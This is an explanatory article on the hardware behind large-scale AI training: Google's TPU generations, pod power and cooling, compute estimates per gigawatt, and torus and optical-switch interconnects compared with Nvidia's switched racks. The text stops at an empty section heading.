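# TPU data centres and the physical buildout behind large-scale AI training

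## What a TPU data centre is and what a training run asks of it

A TPU data centre houses Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Google began using TPUs internally in 2015 and has rented them to outside customers since 2018 through its Cloud TPU service. It also trains its Gemini models on them. Most other developers of large models rely mainly on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which are more general parallel chips. GPU data centres face similar problems of power, cooling and construction.

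Google's *Ironwood* (2025), the announcement of the seventh TPU generation, describes a single machine of 9,216 liquid-cooled chips that draws nearly 10 megawatts. A hundred of these would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers want sites on this scale because models have so far improved with more training computation, and the amount of computation a site can provide depends on how many chips it can power and for how long.

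### What a training run consists of

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices (rectangular tables) that are grouped into layers. Training means finding good values for these parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. In the forward pass, every layer multiplies these lists by its matrices, and the last layer predicts the next token. The software compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and works out, for each parameter, which small change would have improved the prediction. An update rule, called the optimiser, then changes all the parameters a little. Together, the two passes and the update make up one step, which a training run repeats millions of times.

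The cost of a run is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token in the forward pass, which makes two FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications of the same size: one to find how the parameters should change, and one to carry the error back to the layer before. That adds four FLOP, so:

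training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, derives the rule this way. EleutherAI, an open research group, traces it to the scaling-law papers of OpenAI and DeepMind. Epoch AI, which studies trends in machine learning, found that with large batches the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass in every layer except the first.

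Among other things, the rule ignores attention, the operation by which a token draws on the tokens before it. The compute that attention needs per token grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this extra compute to the rest as the text length divided by eight times the model's width. For a model about 8,000 numbers wide, attention needs as much compute as everything else only at around 64,000 tokens, so the rule works well for shorter texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the count should include only the parameters that a token uses.

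Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, partly because model designers favour architectures that scale well on the hardware. When the sides of two square matrices double, the arithmetic grows eightfold but the data only fourfold. Large multiplications therefore give a chip a lot to calculate for each number it fetches, and fetching is the slow part.

Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, shows why one chip is not enough. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* works through the numbers. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at its peak speed of 459 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s), a single TPU v5p, a chip from 2023, would need 435 years. It also has too little memory, since the parameters, the optimiser's records and the saved intermediate results come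 to about 21.6 terabytes and a v5p holds 96 gigabytes. Fitting all of this in memory would take only 225 chips, but they would need 1,752 days, close to five years, to finish the run, so developers use thousands of chips to train faster.

The running time follows from a second formula:

running time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s used for the model's own arithmetic, as calculated with the first formula. On 8,960 v5p chips at 40% utilisation, training Llama 3 70B takes 3.8 million seconds, or 44 days. At 4 million tokens a step, the run has about 3.75 million steps, or about one per second. Thousands of chips have to combine their results in each step before the next can begin.

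### Inside the chip

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in the matrix unit, a square grid of cells called a systolic array. Each cell holds one weight (a parameter of the model). Input numbers enter at one side and move across the grid, one cell per clock cycle. In each cycle, a cell multiplies the input passing through it by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. Finished sums come out at the bottom. Because each input crosses a whole row of cells, the chip fetches it from memory once and uses it many times.

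Google's slides for the 2019 Hot Chips chip-design conference show the second-generation TPU's matrix unit as a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Ironwood's grid is 256 by 256, or 65,536 cells, according to *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* by Jajoo, Mehta and colleagues, who tune models for Ironwood at Google. A larger grid does more per clock tick, but only if the model's matrices fill it. The paper reports that models whose attention works on blocks 64 or 128 numbers wide leave at least half of the matrix unit idle during part of the attention operation.

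A vector unit next to the matrix unit handles operations that apply to each number separately, such as rescaling a layer's outputs. Both units draw on a small on-chip memory, which is filled from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, reports that the on-chip memory can feed the matrix unit about 22 times as fast as HBM can. But Ironwood has only 64 megabytes of on-chip memory, against 192 gigabytes of HBM, so the chip loads matrices in pieces and fetches the next piece while it multiplies the current one.

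The matrix unit sits idle when data isn't fetched fast enough, which is one reason utilisation stays well below 100%. Another is that a run can save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and recalculating them in the backward pass. Jajoo and colleagues estimate that this increases FLOP by 25–30%, and the extra FLOP don't count towards utilisation.

### Eight generations

Comparing TPU generations takes care because their headline speeds refer to different number formats. BF16 stores a number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise, but it also means less data to move and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more numbers per second. Ironwood's peak speed in FP8 is exactly twice its peak in BF16.

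| Year | Generation | Chips per pod | Memory per chip | Peak per chip (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | v1 | no pod | 8 GB | 92 (8-bit whole numbers) |
| 2017 | v2 | 256 | 16 GB | 45 (BF16) |
| 2018 | v3 | 1,024 | 32 GB | 123 (BF16) |
| 2021 | v4 | 4,096 | 32 GB | 275 (BF16) |
| 2023 | v5e | 256 | 16 GB | 197 (BF16) |
| 2023 | v5p | 8,960 | 95 GB | 459 (BF16) |
| 2024 | v6e, Trillium | 256 | 32 GB | 918 (BF16) |
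| 2025 | v7, Ironwood | 9,216 | 192 GB | 2,307 (BF16); 4,614 (FP8) |
| 2026 | 8t | 9,600 | 216 GB | 12,600 (FP4) |
| 2026 | 8i | 1,152 | 288 GB | 10,100 (FP4) |

The specifications for v5p, Trillium and Ironwood come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and those for the eighth generation come from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). In BF16, the one format common to the generations from v2 to Ironwood, the peak performance of a single chip rose about 51-fold in eight years. The peak performance of a whole pod, the largest group of directly linked chips, rose about 1,850-fold, because the pod also grew from 256 chips to 9,216. Much of the progress came from linking more chips, which requires more floor space and electricity.

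The eighth generation is a smaller jump than it looks. Google Cloud advertises nearly three times Ironwood's compute per pod for the 8t, which matches the ratio of the 8t's FP4 peak to Ironwood's FP8 peak. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix unit, which would put the 8t at about 6,300 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, some 37% above Ironwood. A developer who can train in FP4 gets the larger gain, because Ironwood has no FP4 hardware, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes. But ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports from Google's own talk that not all functions map to FP4, so a real run will mix formats and its gain will fall between those two figures. Sources also differ on which format a given speed refers to. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives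 an 8i pod 11.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in FP8, which works out to the same speed per chip that Gupta and Mugazambi list as FP4.

Google Cloud's current product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists Ironwood and Trillium as generally available and every eighth-generation system as "coming soon". Ironwood is therefore the sensible chip for worked examples.

### From the chip to the campus

Four Ironwood chips share a tray, a circuit board with water running over the chips in parallel. An ordinary processor, the host, feeds data to the tray. Sixteen trays fill a rack, for a total of 64 chips. Mujtaba, of the hardware site Wccftech, reports that a fully loaded rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), a set of slides by two of the chip's designers, shows copper cables between the chips inside a rack and optical fibre between racks.

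A full pod has 144 such racks. Google also calls its recent large pods superpods. All 9,216 chips can address one another's memory, 1.77 petabytes in total, over links that Google reserves for TPU traffic. Few jobs need a whole pod, so Google Cloud rents out slices, which are parts of a pod assigned to one job. The smallest slice is a single tray of four chips. The 8t pod has fewer chips per rack, with 9,600 chips in 300 racks, or 32 per rack.

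Traffic outside the pod goes over the data-centre network, which is much slower. For each Ironwood chip, Google Cloud lists 1,200 gigabytes per second inside the pod and 12.5 gigabytes (100 gigabits) per second outside it. A building holds several pods, along with storage, network switches, power equipment and cooling plant. A campus is a group of buildings, usually sharing one grid connection. At 10 megawatts per pod, ten pods would make a 100-megawatt building, and ten such buildings would make a gigawatt campus.

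"A gigawatt" can refer to a data centre's IT power or its facility power, and reporters often don't specify which. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, including chips, hosts, storage and network. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and the losses in transformers and power supplies. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At a PUE of 1.08, a site that takes a gigawatt from the grid has about 926 megawatts for computing.

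### Three loads on the same machines

The training described so far is pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. It runs thousands of chips in lockstep for weeks or months. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy warn that the job's power draw can swing by megawatts within seconds or even milliseconds, because all the chips stop and start together.

Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users. It strains memory bandwidth more than training does, because the model writes its answer one token at a time and the chips must read all the weights in use from HBM again for every token. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 200-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format on 32 TPU v4 chips. Reading the weights once takes about 10 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 100 tokens per second, however fast the matrix unit is.

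The remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip does more operations with each weight it reads. Ironwood can do about 625 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. If each weight takes up one byte and each user requires two operations per weight, it takes around 310 simultaneous requests to keep the matrix unit busy. How To Scale Your Model gives a target of 240 for the older v5e. Below these levels, some arithmetic capacity goes unused. Pre-training has this problem far less, because it uses each weight it reads to process thousands of tokens.

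Post-training comes between pre-training and serving. Developers train a pre-trained model further, now largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the training step makes the successful ones more likely. Making the attempts is the same work as serving, and the updates are ordinary training. Google steers this phase towards its serving chip, the 8i, which suggests that making the attempts is the larger part of the work.

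Gupta and Mugazambi cite these diverging needs as the reason for building two chips in one generation, and the specifications support this. The 8t can do about 1,930 FP4 operations for each byte it can read from HBM, compared with about 1,170 for the 8i. The 8i also has three times as much on-chip memory and a wiring scheme with shorter paths between distant chips.

Still, the division is not strict. Gupta and Mugazambi say that both chips support every phase of a model's life, and Marini (2025), in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, promotes Ironwood for serving but also says that Google trains its own models on the newest TPUs. The same pod can train a model one month and serve users the next. A company that owns a gigawatt of chips therefore has to keep deciding how much of that capacity to use for training the next model and how much for serving customers of the current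 one.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

How much training does a gigawatt buy? Take Ironwood, 1 gigawatt of IT power, and a run of 100 days that uses every chip.

1. A pod of 9,216 chips at 10 megawatts comes to 1.085 kilowatts per chip.
2. One gigawatt then feeds 921,600 chips, exactly 100 pods.
3. At 4,614 trillion FLOP/s each, their joint FP8 peak is 4.25 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
4. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s of that goes into the model.
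5. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That is about 2,300 times the compute used to train Llama 3 70B. By the first formula, it would be enough to train a model that uses 10 trillion parameters per token on about 245 trillion tokens.

The calculation multiplies its factors together, so the result is proportional to each one. A 50-day run gives half as much, as does half the power. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

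| Assumption | Chips in the run | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of IT power, 40% of FP8 peak | 921,600 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.08 | 853,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 kW for each rack of 64 chips | 640,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Half of the chips serve users | 460,800 | 7.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 40% of BF16 peak | 921,600 | 7.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 16% of FP8 peak | 921,600 | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |

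The power per chip is uncertain because Google says only that the pod spans "nearly 10 MW", without saying whether this includes hosts, network or cooling. Mujtaba's figure of more than 100 kilowatts per rack would bring a pod to at least 14.4 megawatts. That figure is probably the most a rack can draw, and a site's average draw would be lower. But site planners have to provide for peaks too, so the true number of chips per gigawatt may well fall between the two rows.

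Utilisation matters more. The 40% has good precedent. Lambda, a cloud company, cites 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model and 46% for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, but those runs used BF16. FP8 doubles the peak speed against which utilisation is measured, without speeding up memory or the links between chips. Liang and Mehta's *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood* reports training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, on 256 Ironwood chips at 3,307 tokens per second per chip in FP8, against 2,590 in BF16. FP8 was therefore only 1.3 times as fast, although its peak is twice as high. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so by the 6-times rule the FP8 run achieved about 16% of peak and the BF16 run about 25%.

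One published recipe on 256 chips is not enough to establish how efficiently Google runs its own models, which it designs together with the chips. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to run efficiently than a plain model like Llama 3, and the 6-times rule does not count their attention computation. Even so, 40% of FP8 peak looks like a good result for Ironwood rather than a typical one, and between 6 × 10²⁷ and 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is a fairer estimate for 100 days on a gigawatt. Both ends of that range assume that 100 pods can work on one model as a single machine and run for 100 days without stopping.

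## How thousands of TPUs are wired into one machine

A hundred pods can work on one model only if the 9,216 chips inside each pod behave like a single computer. The data these chips exchange in each training step depends on how engineers split the work.

### What the chips exchange

Data parallelism, the simplest way to divide the work of training, gives every chip the same model and different text. At the end of the backward pass, each chip has a gradient, a list of changes, one per parameter, computed from its share of the text. The optimiser needs the sum of these gradients, so the chips perform an all-reduce, which adds the gradients together and gives every chip the total.

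The chips can add up their lists of numbers without a central collector. In a ring of four chips, each chip cuts its list into four pieces. It passes one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After three hops, each chip holds the finished total for one piece. This first half is called a reduce-scatter. In the second half, called an all-gather, the chips pass the finished pieces around the ring for three more hops, until every chip has all four.

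A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split each matrix into strips and give each chip one strip. In this scheme, called tensor parallelism, the chips all-gather their inputs before each block of a layer and reduce-scatter the outputs after it, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains. This exchange happens in every layer, so it needs fast links more than any other exchange does. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and needs far less communication, because each chip only passes its results to the next one.

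Mixture-of-experts models also require all-to-all communication. Their sub-networks, called experts, sit on different chips, so each chip may need to send different data to every other chip.

How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* derives how long these exchanges take. For a ring of chips that send data both ways round:

all-gather time = size of the full list ÷ link bandwidth

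An all-reduce takes twice as long. The number of chips does not appear in the formula, because doubling the ring doubles the number of hops but halves the piece each hop carries. As long as the pieces are large, a ring of a thousand chips finishes as fast as a ring of ten.

Bandwidth does matter, as the earlier example of Llama 3 70B on v5p chips shows. The model's gradient has 70 billion numbers, or 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and in an all-reduce about twice that amount passes through every chip. Google Cloud lists 1,200 gigabytes per second for a v5p's direct links, counting both directions, so a chip can send 600 gigabytes per second and the all-reduce takes about 0.47 seconds. Over the data-centre network, at 50 gigabits (6.25 gigabytes) per second per chip, it would take 45 seconds, while a whole training step in that example lasts about one second. Engineers can shrink the exchange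 by combining data and tensor parallelism, and they can hide part of it by sending the last layers' gradients while the backward pass is still computing the earlier ones, but a nearly hundredfold difference is hard to make up this way.

### The torus

Google calls the direct links the inter-chip interconnect (ICI). Every TPU since 2017 has had a built-in router that forwards traffic meant for other chips, so the pod needs no separate switches that read and forward data.

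In the second and third generations, each chip had four links, to its neighbours on the left and right and above and below. The links at the edges wrapped around, so the last chip in a row connected back to the first. A flat grid joined this way in both dimensions forms a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Since v4, Google's large training chips have had six links, with the extra two leading to the neighbours in front and behind, which makes the network a 3D torus. Every chip belongs to three rings, one along each dimension, and ring-based exchanges can run on all three at once.

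The wraparound links halve the longest trip, because data can go round a ring whichever way is shorter. They also let a ring exchange use both directions. How To Scale Your Model says that most communication typically takes twice as long on a slice too small to have these links.

The third dimension helps with traffic that has to cross the machine. Engineers measure the capacity for such traffic as bisection bandwidth, the combined speed of the links they would have to cut to split the machine in half. With 4,096 chips, they would have to cut 128 links in a flat 64 × 64 torus (two lines of 64) and 512 in a 16 × 16 × 16 torus (two faces of 256). In general, bisection bandwidth grows with the square root of the number of chips in a flat torus, and with the number of chips to the power of two thirds in a 3D torus.

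### Cubes and mirrors

A 3D torus of thousands of chips is awkward to build from fixed cables, because some wraparound links have to run the full length of a row of racks and one broken part leaves a hole in the grid. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) describe in *TPU v4* how Google dealt with both problems in the machine it first deployed in 2020. That machine was four times the size of its predecessor and, as far as they know, the first commercial supercomputer with optical circuit switches.

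The building block is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Google's engineers wanted a cube because it has the best bisection bandwidth for its size, and they chose 64 chips because that many fit in one rack with their 16 hosts. The next candidate, 8 × 8 × 8, would have spread 512 chips over several racks. Inside the rack, Google uses passive copper. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) rates it as the cheapest and most reliable medium, but it reaches only about a metre at 200 gigabits per second. The optical links between racks cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

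Each of the cube's six faces has 16 outgoing links, for a total of 96 fibres. Each fibre and its counterpart on the opposite face must connect to the same switch, so that the switch can either close a ring by joining the cube's right side to its own left side or extend the ring by joining it to another cube's left side. The 96 fibres form 48 pairs, so the machine needs 48 switches. Each switch has 128 working ports and 8 spares, and each cube uses two ports per switch, so the machine can have at most 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips.

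An optical circuit switch contains tiny movable mirrors that direct light from one fibre into another. Software can tilt the mirrors in a few milliseconds to send the light to a different fibre. The switch redirects light without decoding the data it carries, so it uses very little power and will carry faster signals if Google upgrades the equipment at the ends. A small optical device called a circulator lets light travel both ways through each fibre, which halves the number of ports and cables needed.

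This simple design connects each input to exactly one output, and changing a connection takes a few milliseconds, which is far too slow for redirecting individual messages. Google therefore sets the mirrors once, before a job starts, and the routers on the chips direct all the messages after that.

### What the switches make possible

For a 256-chip job on TPU v3, the scheduling software had to find 256 idle chips next to one another. On v4 it can take any four idle cubes, adjacent or not, and set the mirrors to connect them into one torus. It can also arrange the same 512 chips in different shapes, such as an 8 × 8 × 8 cube, which has the highest bisection bandwidth, or a long 4 × 4 × 32 bar for a model split into many pipeline stages. Slices used by different customers in the same pod are also physically isolated, because no light passes between them.

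For slices that are twice as long in one direction as in another, Google can also twist the torus. Some wraparound links then return to a shifted position instead of the start of their own row, which shortens the longest paths. Jouppi and colleagues found that twisting raised all-to-all throughput by 63% on a 4 × 4 × 8 slice and by 31% on a 4 × 8 × 8 slice. In a one-day sample from November 2022, 28% of all slices were twisted.

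Broken hosts were the main reason for building the switches. A machine with 4,096 chips has 1,024 hosts, each with four chips. If hosts fail independently and each works 99.9% of the time, all of them work at once only about 36% of the time, and if each works 99% of the time, almost never.

With fixed cables, a 1,024-chip slice needs all 256 hosts in its quarter of the machine to be working, which happens about 8% of the time if each host is available 99% of the time. With the switches, a slice can use any 16 complete cubes. Each cube has 16 hosts, which are all working 85% of the time, so on average about 54 of the 64 cubes are usable. That is enough for three slices, or 75% of the machine. Jouppi and colleagues report the same 75% as the machine's goodput, the share of paid-for machine time spent on useful work, at both 99.0% and 99.5% host availability. They write that without the switches,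 hosts would need 99.9% availability. Since some cubes will always be down, nobody can realistically run two 2,048-chip slices on 4,096 chips. One popular large slice in the November sample had 3,072 chips, which leaves a quarter of the machine as spares.

Installation also became faster. A TPU v3 pod could not be used until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late delivery held up the whole machine. A v4 cube could start work as soon as its own 64 chips and cables were ready. The earlier start is valuable because the chips are a large expense and lose value quickly.

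The whole optical system, including transceivers and fibre, accounted for less than 5% of the machine's capital cost and less than 3% of its power.

### How much the layout matters for speed

Jouppi and colleagues tested the effect of the layout by searching for better configurations of two training jobs, each on 512 chips.

| Job | Original layout | Best layout found | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
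| A large language model, set up by a novice | 4 × 8 × 16 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-3 pre-training, set up by an expert | 8 × 8 × 8 | 4 × 8 × 16 | 1.2 times |

The search changed the shapes of the two jobs in opposite directions, so no single shape is best for every model. But it also changed how the software divided the model among the chips. For GPT-3, for example, it raised the number of pipeline stages from 8 to 16. The gains come from both changes, and the table doesn't separate their effects. The expert's 20% gain is a better guide than the novice's 130% to what an experienced team could expect.

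The most direct evidence on whether the torus beats a conventional network is a simulation by Google's engineers. They modelled a v4 machine in which groups of eight chips kept their direct links and InfiniBand, a fast switched network common in supercomputers, joined the groups. This design would need 568 InfiniBand switches in place of the 48 optical ones. All-reduces ran 1.8 to 2.4 times slower and all-to-alls 1.2 to 2.4 times slower. Because communication is only part of a training step, the engineers estimated that the overall slowdown might be as little as 10%. That modest penalty suggests that cost, availability and flexible scheduling justified the optical design more than raw speed did.

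Google's TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100 GPU both entered use in 2020 and were made with 7-nanometre processes. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which companies submit their own results, TPU v4 systems of about 4,000 chips trained BERT, a small language model, 1.15 times as fast as A100 systems of similar size, and ResNet, an image classifier, 1.67 times as fast. TPU v4 was faster despite its lower peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s, against 312 trillion for the A100. It also used less power. In 64-chip runs of BERT, an A100 with its memory averaged 380 watts and a TPU v4 197 watts; for ResNet, the figures were 273 and 206.

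These results don't isolate the network's effect. Jouppi and colleagues suspect that much of the power difference comes from inside the chip, where the TPU has more memory and reuses each number more often. They also took the two sets of power readings in different companies' data centres. BERT and ResNet are much smaller than current models, and the benchmark had no large language model at the time. Nvidia had announced the A100's successor, the H100, by the time the comparison appeared, though Google's engineers had reason to compare chips of the same age. The figures support only the narrower conclusion that a torus of 4,096 chips could keep up with the best switched GPU systems of its generation on ordinary training jobs.

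### Ironwood and TPU 8t

Google has kept the design and enlarged it. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, explain why an Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips rather than a power of two. Slices of 2,048 chips are popular, and four of them need 128 of the pod's 144 cubes, which leaves 16 as spares. By the same arithmetic as before, 16 spares are enough on average if each host works at least 99.3% of the time. The v4 pod, whose chip count was a power of two, had no such spares.

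A pod's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between its two halves, has grown more slowly than its computing speed. In their 2026 retrospective, Jouppi and colleagues put Ironwood's bisection bandwidth at 76,800 gigabytes per second, three times that of a v4 pod. Peak BF16 computing speed per pod grew 19-fold from v4 to Ironwood. Relative to its computing speed, an Ironwood pod therefore has only about a sixth of the bisection bandwidth of a v4 pod. The Ironwood pod is probably a torus of 16 × 24 × 24 chips, because its bisection bandwidth corresponds to 768 links at 100 gigabytes per second each, which fits that shape. The most distant chips in such a torus are 8 + 12 + 12 = 32 hops apart.

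TPU 8t makes up some of the lost ground. The pod grows only slightly, to 9,600 chips, but Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it has twice Ironwood's bandwidth between chips. The specifications imply that its FP8 speed is about 37% higher than Ironwood's. If so, each chip has nearly 50% more bandwidth per operation. Vahdat adds that the system can route traffic around a faulty link without interrupting the job.

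### Sixteen hops or seven

For the serving chip of the same generation, TPU 8i, Google gave up the torus. Gupta and Mugazambi explain the decision by counting hops between the two most distant chips in a group of 1,024. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16, the farthest chip lies halfway round each of the three rings:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

The new layout, which Google calls Boardfly, has three levels. Four chips share a tray. Eight trays form a group of 32 chips, with a direct copper connection between every pair of trays. Up to 36 groups form a pod, and optical circuit switches directly connect every pair of groups. A full pod has 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at a time; the others are presumably spares.

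*Shiftfly* (Krause, 2026), a study of how such networks scale, counts seven hops on the longest path. A message may need one hop within its tray, one to the tray that has the right optical link, and one to the chip where that link starts. It then takes one hop to the other group and up to three more there. This count is right only if all four chips in a tray connect directly to one another, as Gupta and Mugazambi show in their diagram, although they call the tray a ring in their text.

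How To Scale Your Model estimates that each hop takes about a microsecond, so Boardfly saves up to nine microseconds per message. This matters when messages are small and frequent, as they are in serving. For each token it generates, a mixture-of-experts model with 60 layers needs two all-to-alls per layer, one to send the token to its experts and one to bring the results back. If each of these 120 exchanges has to wait for the most distant chip, the shorter paths save about a millisecond per token. A user who receives 100 tokens per second waits ten milliseconds for each, so the saving would be about a tenth of the wait. Google advertises up to 50% lower latency for workloads dominated by communication.

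In training, the delay per hop hardly matters. How To Scale Your Model calculates that on the older v5e, this delay dominates transfer time only when a chip sends less than about 45 kilobytes at a time, and the gradients of a large model total gigabytes. In a dense model, where every token uses all the parameters, nearly all the traffic consists of all-reduces, all-gathers and reduce-scatters. These operations pass data around rings from neighbour to neighbour, so each hop delivers data that the receiving chip needs, and the length of the longest path across the machine doesn't matter.

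Mixture-of-experts models strain the torus in training for a different reason, which is limited bandwidth. Data sent to a distant expert uses capacity on every link it crosses, because each chip along the route has to forward it. Two random chips on a ring are a quarter of the ring apart on average. In a 16 × 16 × 16 torus, the average trip is therefore 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 hops, and an all-to-all across the whole machine uses 12 times the link capacity it would need if every chip could reach every other directly. In the probable shape of an Ironwood pod, the average is 16 hops.

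Engineers can shorten the trips data makes between chips by placing a model's experts close together. Within a single cube of 64 chips, the average trip is only 3 hops, and the rest of the pod can run other copies of the model on different text. But this ties the model's design to the shape of the machine, and it becomes harder as developers spread more experts over more chips.

Google still chose the torus for TPU 8t, and Krause's analysis of Boardfly suggests the reason was scale. Boardfly needs a direct connection between every pair of groups, and each group has only 40 optical ports, so it can link at most 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. A machine of 400,000 chips would need 12,499 ports per group. A torus needs six links per chip at any size. Krause proposes replacing the top level of Boardfly with a sparser pattern. In simulations, this does worse than Boardfly at the size of a pod, with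 a longest path of 11 hops, but better in very large machines, with 19 hops against 23 at 400,000 chips.

### Nvidia's alternative

Nvidia links far fewer, more powerful chips through switches. Its current rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes nine trays of switches in each rack, which connect every GPU to every other over NVLink, Nvidia's counterpart to ICI. Unlike Google's mirrors, these switches read each message and forward it to its destination, so a GPU can send data to all the others at any time without anyone setting up a path first. The switches can also do arithmetic on passing data, which speeds up exchanges such as all-reduces.

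The table compares the Nvidia rack with Google's two newest pods. The rack's speeds come from StorageReview and its memory figure from Nvidia. The link bandwidth of TPU 8t comes from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

| | TPU 8t pod | TPU 8i pod | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the linked group | 9,600 | 1,024 active | 72 |
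| Peak FP4 speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 12,600 | 10,100 | 35,000 in training |
| Link bandwidth per chip, both directions | 2.4 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| High-bandwidth memory in the group | 2,070 TB | 295 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Longest path | about 33 hops | 7 hops | through one switch |

A Rubin GPU has 1.5 times the link bandwidth of a TPU 8t, and its practical advantage in an all-to-all is much larger, because none of that bandwidth goes to forwarding other chips' messages. Programmers also don't have to consider which GPU holds which expert, because all GPUs in the rack are equally far apart. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* credits this property for the dominance of an earlier Nvidia rack in serving large mixture-of-experts models, whose experts can spread over dozens of chips without using the slower network outside the rack. With stronger chips, engineers can also split a model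 into fewer pieces.

The design's weakness is that the group is small. A single NVL72 rack already contains about 5,000 copper cables totalling two miles, according to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware. Copper reaches only about a metre at these speeds, so it is hard to extend the same wiring to the next rack. Nvidia's standard block of eight racks has 576 GPUs, but traffic between the racks goes over a separate network that gives each GPU 1.6 terabits per second, about a ninth of what NVLink provides in one direction.

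Programmers of large training runs on GPUs therefore have to deal with two networks of very different speeds once a run exceeds 72 chips. In their retrospective, Jouppi and colleagues argue for the torus mainly because it avoids this. They also object that if every rack needed its own switches and spare chips, as Nvidia's kind does, these could take up nearly half the space, whereas Google can keep a few spare cubes for the whole pod. They are defending their own design, and their colleagues' earlier estimate of a 10% slowdown with InfiniBand implies that a second, slower network need not slow a well-organised run very much.

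The choice of network probably depends most on the model. In a dense model, chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, and the torus gives thousands of chips fast links for this at low cost. The more a model relies on experts, the more it gains from a network in which every chip can reach every other directly. Google's switch to Boardfly for serving supports this view. The case is less clear for training, because large batches hide the network delays and engineers have time to tune where the experts are placed for a run that lasts months.

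At the largest scales, neither design can connect every chip with its fast links. A hundred thousand TPU 8t chips fill 11 pods, while matching their combined FP4 peak would take 36,000 Rubin GPUs in 500 racks. Nvidia's customers therefore have to send much more of their traffic between racks than TPU users send between pods. To carry it, Nvidia gives each GPU four times the external bandwidth of a TPU 8t, which ITPro lists at 400 gigabits per second.

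## Training across many pods and several sites

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of FP8 peak, one Ironwood pod would need 340 days for a run of that size. Ten pods would need 34 days and draw about 100 megawatts, roughly the load of one large building. So as training runs grow, they need more than one pod before they need more than one building.

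Power becomes the obstacle later, as runs grow. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. After two years at that rate, a run would need 250 Ironwood pods and 2.5 gigawatts to finish in the same 34 days, or 1.25 gigawatts with chips twice as efficient. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI campus in November 2026, with about 1.04 gigawatts of IT power. Data is much easier to move than electricity (Koley and Singh, *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, 2026), so Google builds where it can get power and uses fibre to spread its AI work over several campuses.

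### How pods divide the work

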